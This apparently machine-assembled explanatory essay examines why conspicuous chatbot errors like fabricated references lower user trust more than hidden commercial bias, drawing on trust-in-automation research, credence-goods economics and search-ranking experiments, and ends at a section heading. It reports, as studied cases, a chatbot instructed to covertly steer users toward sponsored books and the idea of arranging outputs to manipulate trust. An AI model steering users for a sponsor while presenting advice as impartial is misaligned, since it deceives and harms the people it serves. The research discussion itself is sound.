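# Why conspicuous AI errors erode user trust more than quiet commercial bias

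## Trust, visible errors and hidden bias: the terms of the comparison

Researchers in psychology, engineering and economics study why people act on AI output they cannot fully check, and how their trust changes once they know the output was faulty. A chatbot's answers can be faulty in at least two ways. They can contain mistakes, such as a false statement or an invented source, and they can favor whatever pays the provider or a sponsor. People who catch a mistake often trust the system less afterwards. Few people notice the commercial bias, and those who miss it trust the system as much as before.

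A student might ask a chatbot for research on sleep and memory, receive five references complete with authors, journals and years, and then search a library catalogue for the third and find that no such paper exists. An invented fact, quotation or source like this is called a fabrication or, in everyday speech, a hallucination. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of the references that language models produce, cites earlier findings that fabricated references often pair real authors with fictitious titles. A reader who recognises the names may therefore not check whether the paper exists.

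Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a crime novel, enjoys the one it warmly recommends, and never learns that the publisher paid for the promotion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, created an experimental version of this case. Participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue, some with the help of a chatbot instructed to nudge them toward sponsored titles. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so on average those books should have been neither better nor worse than the rest. A participant could not have detected the steering by reading the book.

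### What trust and reliance mean

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, which researchers can measure without asking people how they feel.

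Trust and reliance usually move together, but Lee and See mention other influences on reliance, such as workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. With chatbots, it is more common for people to distrust the system and use it anyway. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who had more faith in their teaching assistants than in AI, but went to the AI more often because it was available at night and nobody would judge them for a silly question. One student thought AI was terrible at mathematics but still depended on it at two in the morning.

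Eight students are a very small sample, but a national survey found a similar pattern. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults, 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. At least 30% of respondents had therefore used AI for research without trusting it that much.

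Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured both how reliable participants considered an AI adviser and how often they adopted its position. Participants answered a set of reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with the adviser. For some participants, it argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet adopted its position 61% of the time on the final question, the one they had felt least sure about. In another experiment, the final question was one that participants had answered correctly and confidently. An equally bad adviser persuaded only 21% of those who had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation. People who know little about a question may follow an adviser they consider unreliable.

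*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two concepts, accordingly recommends treating reliance as behaviour, separate from trust. The distinction matters for both visible errors and hidden bias. The student with the fake reference may report less trust in the chatbot but keep using it, and the novel reader may tell a pollster that AI is untrustworthy but still buy the sponsored book.

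Whether a level of trust is good depends on how well it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine that would have served them well.

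Lee and See also distinguish three grounds for trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it, including whether the adviser has a motive to lie). A fabricated reference is evidence about performance, while a hidden sponsor concerns purpose. Calibrated trust in a chatbot therefore has to match both its reliability and its impartiality, and a user can be right about one and wrong about the other. This also means that losing trust is not always harmful. The student who now checks every reference may have become better calibrated, while the novel reader, whose trust has not changed, trusts too much.

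### Two kinds of fault, two degrees of visibility

The student's case and the reader's case differ in the kind of fault and in whether the user can see it. A fault is conspicuous if the user can recognise it soon after it happens, and quiet if it occurs in answers that look acceptable individually. These two distinctions give four combinations.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Noticed fabrication: the student looks up a reference and finds that the paper does not exist | Unnoticed mistake: the user accepts a wrong answer, or copies an invented reference into an essay |
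| Commercial bias | Labelled advertisement: the chatbot promotes a product that carries a "Sponsored" label | Covert steering: the chatbot promotes a sponsor's product as if the advice were impartial |

Public discussion tends to compare the top left cell, visible errors, with the bottom right cell, hidden bias. These cells differ in both the kind of fault and its visibility. If trust falls in the first case and holds steady in the second, people may mind mistakes more than bias, or they may have noticed only the mistakes. The effect of the kind of fault can be tested by comparing cells within a column, such as a mistake and a bias that users have both noticed, and the effect of visibility by comparing cells within a row.

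The top right cell has many examples. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained such a reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes the team as naming deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell bogus research) as possible causes besides chatbots.

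Expertise in the technology does not seem to give much protection either. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which had passed review. The same invented reference can be obvious to a student who looks it up but go unnoticed by an author who does not, so an error's visibility depends on the user and the situation as well as on the error itself.

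Labelled advertisements fit this comparison less well. Salvi and colleagues warned some participants in their experiment that the chatbot would promote certain books, and put a "Sponsored" label beside them. This makes the commercial interest visible, but unlike a fabrication, it is announced in advance. A hidden bias that the user later discovers is more like a mistake that the user catches. Labelled advertisements alone may therefore not show how users react to discovered bias, because users may forgive an interest that the provider has declared and resent the same interest when they uncover it themselves.

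### Four factors in the cost of a fault

How much trust does a type of fault cost a system? It helps to split the answer into four factors:

- f, the frequency: how often the fault occurs, as a share of answers;
- n, the noticing rate: the share of people exposed to the fault who realise that it occurred;
- b, the blame rate: the chance that a user who has noticed the fault holds the system responsible;
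- d, the drop: how much trust the user loses after blaming the system.

The expected loss of trust per answer is f × n × b × d, so if any factor is close to zero, the loss is too, even when the other factors are large.

A difference in the total trust lost to two faults doesn't by itself show which one people consider worse, because the total also depends on how often each fault occurs and how often users notice it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a mistake, that users notice half of these, that they blame the chatbot for 80% of those they notice, and that each blamed mistake lowers trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The expected loss is 0.2 points per answer. Suppose also that half of the answers lean toward a sponsor, that users notice 2% of these, that they blame the chatbot for half of those they notice, and that each blamed case lowers trust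 by 30 points. The expected loss is 0.15 points per answer, which is less than the loss from mistakes, even though the bias is ten times as frequent and does three times as much damage when users blame the chatbot for it. If users noticed half of the biased answers, the loss would rise to 3.75 points, almost nineteen times the loss from mistakes. How bad people consider a fault is reflected in how often they blame the chatbot after noticing it and how much trust they lose when they do.

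*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides evidence on the first two factors. The study used AI models to annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed. When newer models answered a sample of the same prompts, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were invisible, so better models had lowered f without a comparable improvement in n.

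Users probably notice more than the visible 12% of mistakes, though the transcripts are not enough to determine how many more. A user who says nothing may have noticed the fault and left. In addition, 63% of the conversations consisted of a single exchange, so the user had no later turn in which to complain, and the test of newer models used only conversations of this kind. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

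Other work suggests that many users would not notice errors or bias in any case. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who sought legal advice from AI, found that most acted on the advice without reporting that they had checked it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how users treat false answers, describes an experiment in which people enjoyed an AI search tool more than the alternative even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Commercial bias also went largely unreported in the study by Salvi and colleagues, where only 22.3% of the participants whom the chatbot actively steered reported any bias.

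Noticing a problem is a separate step from blaming the chatbot for it. A student who cannot find a paper the chatbot cited may suspect the library catalogue or a badly worded question. Something similar may happen with advertisements. When asked about bias, many participants in the labelled condition failed to name the promoted books, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that they did not connect sponsorship with bias in the chatbot. If so, the label had a high n but a low b.

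The formula simplifies by treating every fault as a separate event. In practice, a user who has caught one fabrication looks harder for the next, so n rises with experience. If a newspaper reported a year of hidden steering, users would learn of it all at once, and their loss of trust might not equal the sum of many small losses.

### Why users cannot judge impartial advice

Users rarely notice commercial bias partly because advice is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after use. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good, since the buyer can inspect them in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, since the buyer has to drink it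 to judge it. Darby and Karni added credence goods as a third category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

Car repair is the standard illustration. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new shoes work just as well as they would have if the old ones had been worn out, so the driver cannot tell from driving whether the advice was honest.

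A chatbot supplies all of these goods in one conversation. A reference is close to a search good, because a student can look it up before using it. Computer code is often an experience good, because the user finds out whether it works by running it. The impartiality of a recommendation is a credence good. Suppose the best available novel would be worth 10 to a reader and the sponsored one is worth 8. The reader enjoys a good book but can't see the missing 2 without knowing what the chatbot would have recommended without the sponsor. The advice can be biased even if the sponsored novel happens to be the best one for this reader, because the chatbot would also have promoted it to someone it suited badly.

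Paying closer attention helps users detect commercial bias far less than it helps them detect fabrications. Students catch more fake references when they check carefully, but reading a sponsored novel carefully tells the reader little about whether the sponsorship influenced its recommendation.

Customers of mechanics at least know that they have reason to worry. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the worry persists after the customer has paid for the repair. Buyers who distrust an expert's incentives may also stay away altogether. In one set of simulated markets in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), AI models played both the experts and the customers, and no customer approached an expert. One reason was that most experts set prices that openly rewarded them for choosing the cheap treatment, although customers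 also avoided an expert whose prices gave no such incentive. The user of a sponsored chatbot sees no such price list and, without disclosure, may have no particular reason to be wary. The user also has only one answer to judge by, whereas someone who could ask the same question hundreds of times, with and without a sponsor, could measure the bias.

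## How a noticed error lowers trust, and how trust returns

A student who looks up a paper cited by a chatbot and finds that it doesn't exist can recognise the error from a single answer. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied what people do after they notice a machine's mistake, first with factory controllers and later with AI. People usually start with an expectation of how well the machine will perform, and a failure they notice contradicts that expectation and lowers their trust. They may then rely on the machine less, and trust returns slowly, if at all. The evidence that trust falls is strong, but the evidence that reliance falls with it is mixed.

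### Expectations before the first failure

People tend to expect a lot from a machine they haven't used before. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which university students searched pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had told them why it might err. That explanation raised trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

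*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) measured how unrealistic such expectations can be. In one of five studies, participants forecast how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and could bet on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. People who had seen neither kind of forecast guessed that the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was six. People who had watched the model make ten forecasts, and learned the right answer each time, still guessed 15.

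Disappointment may not fully explain this loss of trust, however. In a related study with the same task, people who had watched the model said it performed about as well as they had expected, yet they too became less willing to bet on it.

### The fall in trust

The founding experiments are in Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant either by hand or through three automatic controllers, and Lee repeatedly asked them how much they trusted the controllers. Trust fell most sharply right after a fault, but the effect spread over several trials. After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered, whereas a persistent fault kept lowering it until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published a journal article on the work, also in 1992.

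Muir and Moray reported two further experiments of this kind in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). They found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's output. The result has been influential, but the study's entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, also titled *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists only one attempt to repeat it, by a different team in 2021, and records that attempt as a failure. Other experiments on process control have found that faults had fairly small effects on trust and that later error-free operation could restore it.

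Experiments outside the simulated plant support the general claim that people react more strongly to failures than to successes. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials they made a first choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then made a final choice. Their trust, tracked from trial to trial, changed more after the aid's failures than after its successes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same imbalance among people who supervised a process with a fault-finding aid. The aid's failures had a larger effect than its correct recommendations on both their trust and their tendency to accept its advice without checking.

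How far trust falls also depends on the kind of error. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan and colleagues gave people an automated aid for detecting targets. Some aids missed only targets that were hard to see, while others also missed easy ones. People who had seen the aid miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and their overall performance suffered. False alarms had much the same effect as misses. The participants seem to have reasoned that a machine that fails at something easy must be even worse at something hard. But what is difficult for a machine often differs from what is difficult for a person, so this inference is less sound for a machine than for a human colleague.

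A fabricated reference may strike users in a similar way, since a person could have avoided it by checking a library catalogue. The user's skill probably matters too. Lee and See's review describes a driving study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a city the drivers knew, where they felt able to find their own way.

### From lower trust to lower reliance

In the simulated plants, Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation they trusted and took over by hand where they distrusted it. Lee's statistical model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. It included the operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control and each person's general leaning toward or away from automation. Trust alone would not have been enough, because an operator who distrusts a controller may still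 use it if running the plant by hand seems even riskier.

Dietvorst and colleagues tested reliance on a statistical model with money at stake. In their first study, 361 participants played an admissions officer and used real business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Before the main task, one group saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group made its own 15 forecasts with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

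Participants would have earned $1.78 on average with the model's forecasts, against $1.38 with their own, but those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This was also true when the alternative was another person's forecasts, and in the airline task, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model do better than the human. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

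Participants forgave human errors more readily than the model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing the human's larger errors reliably reduced confidence in the human in only one of four studies. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have seen a human error as temporary and a model's error as a permanent defect.

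Reliance also fell further than stated confidence did, so a questionnaire would have understated the change in behaviour. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model err. The experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier found the opposite mismatch. Participants who were unsure of an answer often followed an adviser they considered unreliable. The two results are compatible if people compare a system with their alternatives. Dietvorst's participants could use their own forecasts, while those in the other experiment had little alternative to the adviser.

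*Algorithm Aversion* is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, not how often they use algorithms in general, as Logg (2019) and her co-authors point out. Writers still often cite it as proof that people dislike algorithms. Participants who had not seen the model's forecasts were more confident in it than in the human. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms much more willingly when they don't see the errors, as is often true of patients whose doctors consult an algorithm out of sight.

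### Why failures outweigh successes

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied public attitudes to risk, used the name "asymmetry principle" for the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He argued that this is partly because harmful events are more visible. People can hear about and remember an accident or a lie at a nuclear power plant, while a day of safe operation hardly seems like an event. He also argued that people give bad news more weight than good news when they have heard both.

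A simple rule can express the principle. Let T be a user's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each answer that seems successful, trust rises by a(1 − T), a fixed fraction of the distance still left to full trust. After each noticed failure, it falls by bT, a fixed fraction of the trust the user had. (Here b measures the size of the fall and has nothing to do with the blame rate in the earlier formula. For simplicity, the rule assumes that users blame the system for every fault they notice.)

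Suppose a = 0.05 and b = 0.30. These values are illustrative, not estimates from an experiment. A user whose trust stands at 0.80 catches the chatbot in a mistake, and trust drops by 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, to 0.56. The next good answer restores only 0.05 × 0.44 = 0.022. Each good answer closes 5% of the remaining gap between trust and 1, so after k good answers trust equals 1 − 0.44 × 0.95^k. It passes 0.80 again at the 16th good answer.

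Over a long period of use, trust settles around a level at which gains and losses balance. Let p be the share of answers in which the user notices a fault. The average gain per answer is then (1 − p)a(1 − T), and the average loss is pbT. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the resting level:

T* = (1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pb)

The share p is the frequency of faults multiplied by the noticing rate. The rule counts an unnoticed fault as a success, because the answer looks fine to the user, who then trusts the system slightly more. The table shows the size of this effect.

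| Answers with a fault | Faults noticed | Noticed faults per answer (p) | Resting trust (T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 15% | 0.0075 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.045 | 0.78 |

A chatbot with faults in 30% of its answers ends up with slightly more trust than one with faults in 5%, if users notice only 15% of the first chatbot's faults and all of the second's. The calculation is the same for mistakes and commercial bias, except that b would be larger for whichever kind of fault users minded more.

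Reacting more strongly to a failure than to a success can be rational, because a failure is more informative when failures are rare. If someone's opinion of a system rests on 20 past answers, 19 of them right, one more right answer would raise the observed success rate from 95% to 95.2%, while one more wrong answer would lower it to 90.5%. But unlike a careful statistician, many participants in *Algorithm Aversion* turned away from a forecaster they had just seen outperform the alternative.

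The rule also treats the noticing rate as fixed, but attention depends on trust. Lee found that operators monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray also found less monitoring when trust was high. The same chatbot could therefore keep two users at different levels of trust indefinitely. A user who checks every answer catches every fault and stays near 0.76, while a user with little reason to check notices 15% of the faults and stays near 0.96. A chance discovery may determine whether the second user's trust ever falls to the first user's level.

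### Slow recovery

According to the rule, trust always recovers once a system starts performing well. Two experiments suggest that this is too optimistic.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, built a betting game around a simulated AI that answered questions and stated how confident it was. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers. In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time over 60 questions, and its stated confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. For another group, the only difference was that the AI gave confidently wrong answers to questions 11 through 15.

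Those five answers had a lasting effect. The affected group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. The researchers separately tested different numbers of confidently wrong answers. One lowered bets by half a cent, which could be chance, while three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents. Seven or nine lowered bets no further, but participants' earnings kept falling.

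People who had seen five wrong answers regained much of their ability to judge the AI, but not their willingness to bet. On the last 20 questions, they judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had seen no wrong answers, yet they still bet 5.3 cents to the other group's 6.8. By then their caution was costing them money. The simple rule would have predicted a full recovery, with five failures lowering trust from 0.80 to 0.13 and 29 successes restoring it. The comparison is rough because the game continued for 45 questions and the AI got some of those wrong too, though with low confidence.

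The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. Participants bet on their own verdict about the AI, so someone convinced that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet therefore showed doubt about when to believe the AI, which is related to distrust but not the same. The sessions also averaged less than seven minutes. The experiment predates most people's everyday use of chatbots, and its AI was a script, so it is better evidence about how people respond to confident errors than about how much users trust any current system.

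Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes the second experiment, in which the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials but users' trust kept dropping to the end. Under the rule with the illustrative values, trust would have fallen at first and then climbed well before the last trial. One explanation Dalhousie University offers is that users learned early on to ignore the recommendations, because their own judgement was better, and then never noticed the improvement. In another group that started at 70% reliability, trust did rise as the system improved.

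Similarly, operators in the simulated plant who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic controller at work. A success can rebuild trust only if the user sees it. Someone who stops using a chatbot after it fabricates a reference gets no further evidence about it, and may keep judging later versions by the one that failed.

The order of successes and failures also matters. Take a user with trust of 0.80 who sees 14 answers, one of them wrong. Under the rule, trust ends at 0.77 if the error comes first and at 0.63 if it comes last. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested timing with a similar sequence. Each of 364 participants saw 14 images with an AI's verdict on whether the image posed a security risk or was harmful to children. The AI made either no errors or one, which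 was serious or minor and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

Trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging outputs so that a session ends well. But the earlier robot studies they review differ on which errors reduce trust most. In one, it was failures at the end of a task, and in another, severe errors at the start. The simple rule can produce only the first pattern, because under it the effect of every early experience fades. A lasting bad first impression, like the one in the Dalhousie experiment, would require a different model.

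### What chatbot users report

Laboratory participants learn immediately when a machine was wrong, but most chatbot users have to find out for themselves. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed people online about their everyday experience, using ChatGPT as its example. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, and 187 of the 192 participants used chatbots. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

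Fabrications appear to do less damage to trust in these figures than in the experiments, possibly in part because only 68% of the users said they had personally encountered a hallucination. Another 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Many in these last two groups may be among the 49% whose trust was unchanged, since they had no definite experience to react to. Others had started out sceptical and had little trust to lose.

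The 31% figure for significant losses of trust is a poor estimate of how much trust people lose when they catch an error in ordinary use. The survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, and some lost trust immediately. One wrote that the example cast doubt on every answer AI had ever given them. These participants lost trust because they learned that such errors exist, not because they caught one, which is still evidence that awareness matters.

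Few participants gave up on the chatbot. Two said they used it less, and others had gone back to ordinary web searches for information. One had become a little suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Checking the chatbot's answers was a more common response. Asked about their habits, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did.

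Users who start checking an AI's answers are relying on it less, but usage figures would not show this. A student who looks up every reference may ask as many questions as before but act on fewer of the answers. A company that measured only the number of conversations could conclude that fabrications had done it no harm.

People may overstate how often they check, though. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who claimed to verify everything also accepted the chatbot's summaries uncritically. They also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The survey of hallucinations collected answers at only one point in time and did not observe behaviour, so it cannot show whether anyone relied on AI less after an error.

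### Narrower trust instead of less trust

Ryser and colleagues interpret their results as recalibration, meaning that users who encounter hallucinations mostly learn when to trust a chatbot and when to check it, and a general loss of trust is the exception. If so, a single number for trust, as in the updating rule, can't capture the main effect, because a user might stop trusting a chatbot's references but still trust its help with grammar.

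Some of the evidence fits this view. About 11% of the participants said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One reported trusting the information completely when an error would not matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Muir and Moray had found something similar among plant operators, whose distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions but not to an independent component.

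Other experiments found more spillover. Ross (2008) found that when people worked with several aids of mixed reliability, their experience with one aid biased their trust in the others. Dhuliawala and colleagues ran a version of their betting game with trivia and mathematics questions, and inserted confidently wrong answers into only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants distinguished between the two, but more than half of the loss carried over to questions where the AI had given them no new reason for doubt.

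The updating rule can fit both findings if people have a separate level of trust for each kind of task, and a failure in one also lowers their trust in the others, but by less. How much carries over probably depends on how separate the tasks seem. The operators in the simulated plant could see distinct pieces of equipment, and the betting game labelled its questions. A chatbot presents a legal answer, a reference and a shopping tip in the same window and the same tone, so users have to distinguish the kinds of task themselves.

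Users may set the limits of their trust in the wrong place for detecting commercial bias. They learn from the faults they notice, which are mostly factual errors, so they become careful where a factual error would have serious consequences. One participant in the survey would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in an unfamiliar field, but relied heavily on its accuracy for everyday questions and when deciding what to buy.

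## How search ranking and paid placement steer people

People asked search engines what to buy before they asked chatbots, and researchers have studied for about twenty years how search results influence choices. A search engine can steer users by the order of its links alone, without showing them anything false. Users look at the top results first, tend to take a high rank as a sign of quality, and stop once they find something acceptable. The promoted link leads to a real page, so a user who follows it sees no obvious error.

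### Why the top results get the clicks

*America's Digital Shield* (2023), the psychologist Robert Epstein's testimony to the US Senate, reprints a paper that cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result received 32.5% of the clicks and the second 17.6%, while only 8.5% went to results beyond the first page. The last result on the first page got 2.4 times as many clicks as the first result on the second page, although the two are adjacent in the ranking.

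A top search result may get more clicks because it is the best one or because it comes first. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) separated the two explanations by rearranging Google's results. College students carried out ten search tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant to the task. They examined the rearranged pages more carefully, but that did not make up for the worse order. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page.

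In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated Pan's experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany and found a smaller role for position. Position influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Google's top result drew about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% when it stood second, and about half when it stood last. Moving it down one place reduced its first clicks by almost a third, though its text had not changed.

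The sample was tiny, and most of the students were studying library science or a related subject. Their tasks also had clear answers, such as the homepage of Hamburg's zoo, so a wrong link was easy to recognise. Position may matter more in a search for a good hotel, where many links look acceptable.

Even users who don't particularly trust the ranking will favor the top results if they stop early. Suppose ten results are equally good, and a user has a 50% chance of finding each one acceptable. The user reads them in order, clicks the first acceptable one, and stops. The first result then gets half of the clicks, the second a quarter, and the tenth about one in a thousand. Each of the user's choices is sensible, but whoever sets the order largely determines which results get clicked.

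Many users seem to trust search rankings. According to Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, users learn that the top result is best from searches for simple facts, which make up about 86% of searches and almost always have the right answer at the top. They then apply that lesson to questions such as which restaurant to choose. In one of Epstein's experiments, answers to simple questions appeared at random positions in the list, and politically biased results then had less influence on the participants. If this explanation is right, people rely on the ranking for answers they can't check because it has worked for simple facts, which they can check.

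### Biased rankings and undecided voters

The paper in Epstein's testimony reports the best-known experiments on this kind of influence. Epstein and Ronald Robertson published it in 2015 and called the influence of biased rankings on opinions the "search engine manipulation effect." They began with three laboratory experiments in San Diego, each with 102 eligible voters. The participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, whom few of them knew. They said which one they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes researching both on a mock search engine, and then chose again.

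All participants had access to the same 30 real web pages, spread over five pages of results. One group saw them ranked from most favorable to Gillard to most favorable to Abbott, a second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a balanced order. After the search, the number of participants who chose the candidate their ranking favored had risen by 48.4%.

The researchers asked participants if anything about the rankings had bothered them, and counted those whose written comments mentioned bias as having noticed it. A quarter noticed in the first experiment. In the second, the researchers disguised the bias slightly by giving fourth place to a page that favored the other candidate, and 15% noticed. In the third, they put such a page in third place, and nobody noticed.

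Epstein and Robertson repeated the third experiment online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. After the search, 54% of participants who saw the balanced order chose Gillard, compared with 70% of those whose ranking favored her and 33% of those whose ranking favored Abbott. Before the search, the three groups had differed by less than three percentage points.

The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet voted. They knew the three main candidates well, and the number choosing the favored candidate rose by only 10.6%. About ten participants (0.5%) showed that they had noticed the bias.

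Two later papers from Epstein's group found similar shifts. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) used the 2015 British election, with participants recruited online from 39 countries. Epstein and Li tested opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation among Americans who said they had no strong views on the topic.

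| Topic of the search | Participants | Increase in people choosing the favored side | Share who noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election, San Diego, undisguised | 102 | 48.4% | 25% |
| Australian election, San Diego, slight disguise | 102 | 63.3% | 15% |
| Australian election, San Diego, stronger disguise | 102 | 36.7% | 0% |
| Australian election, United States online, stronger disguise | 2,100 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
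| Indian election, during the campaign | 2,150 | 10.6% | 0.5% |
| British election, online, no warning | 1,200 | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | 378 | 25.0% | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 394 | 30.9% | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 365 | 17.8% | 28.6% |

The share of participants who noticed the bias varies far more than the often-quoted figure from India suggests. In the fracking experiment, half noticed an undisguised bias, yet opinions shifted about as much as in other experiments. All of these rates probably understate how many people noticed, because participants who saw the bias were counted as unaware if it didn't bother them or they didn't write about it.

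### Noticing the bias and being warned about it

People who noticed the bias on their own were not protected from it. In the experiment on the British election, the number choosing the favored candidate rose by 67.9% among those who mentioned bias and by 36.8% among the rest. The large American experiment showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust the search order so much that a one-sided page seems to confirm the favored candidate's superiority. Being won over to David Cameron might also have made people more likely to mention that the articles favored him.

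On either account, users may notice that the results favor one side without blaming the search engine, perhaps because they conclude that most good sources happen to prefer Cameron. Their trust in the search engine would then hardly change.

Explicit warnings worked better. In two further experiments on the British election, each with 1,200 participants, Epstein and colleagues placed a banner above the results stating which candidate the ranking favored. The banner reduced the increase in people choosing that candidate from 39.0% to 22.1%. Also marking each link with the candidate it supported reduced the increase to 13.8%, and participants spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the effect.

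Only 21.5% of the participants who saw the banner disclosing the bias mentioned bias afterwards, and only 23.4% of those who also saw the marks on each link did. Some may have ignored the banner. Others presumably read it and were not bothered, which is further evidence that the question failed to identify many people who knew about the bias.

### From the laboratory to elections

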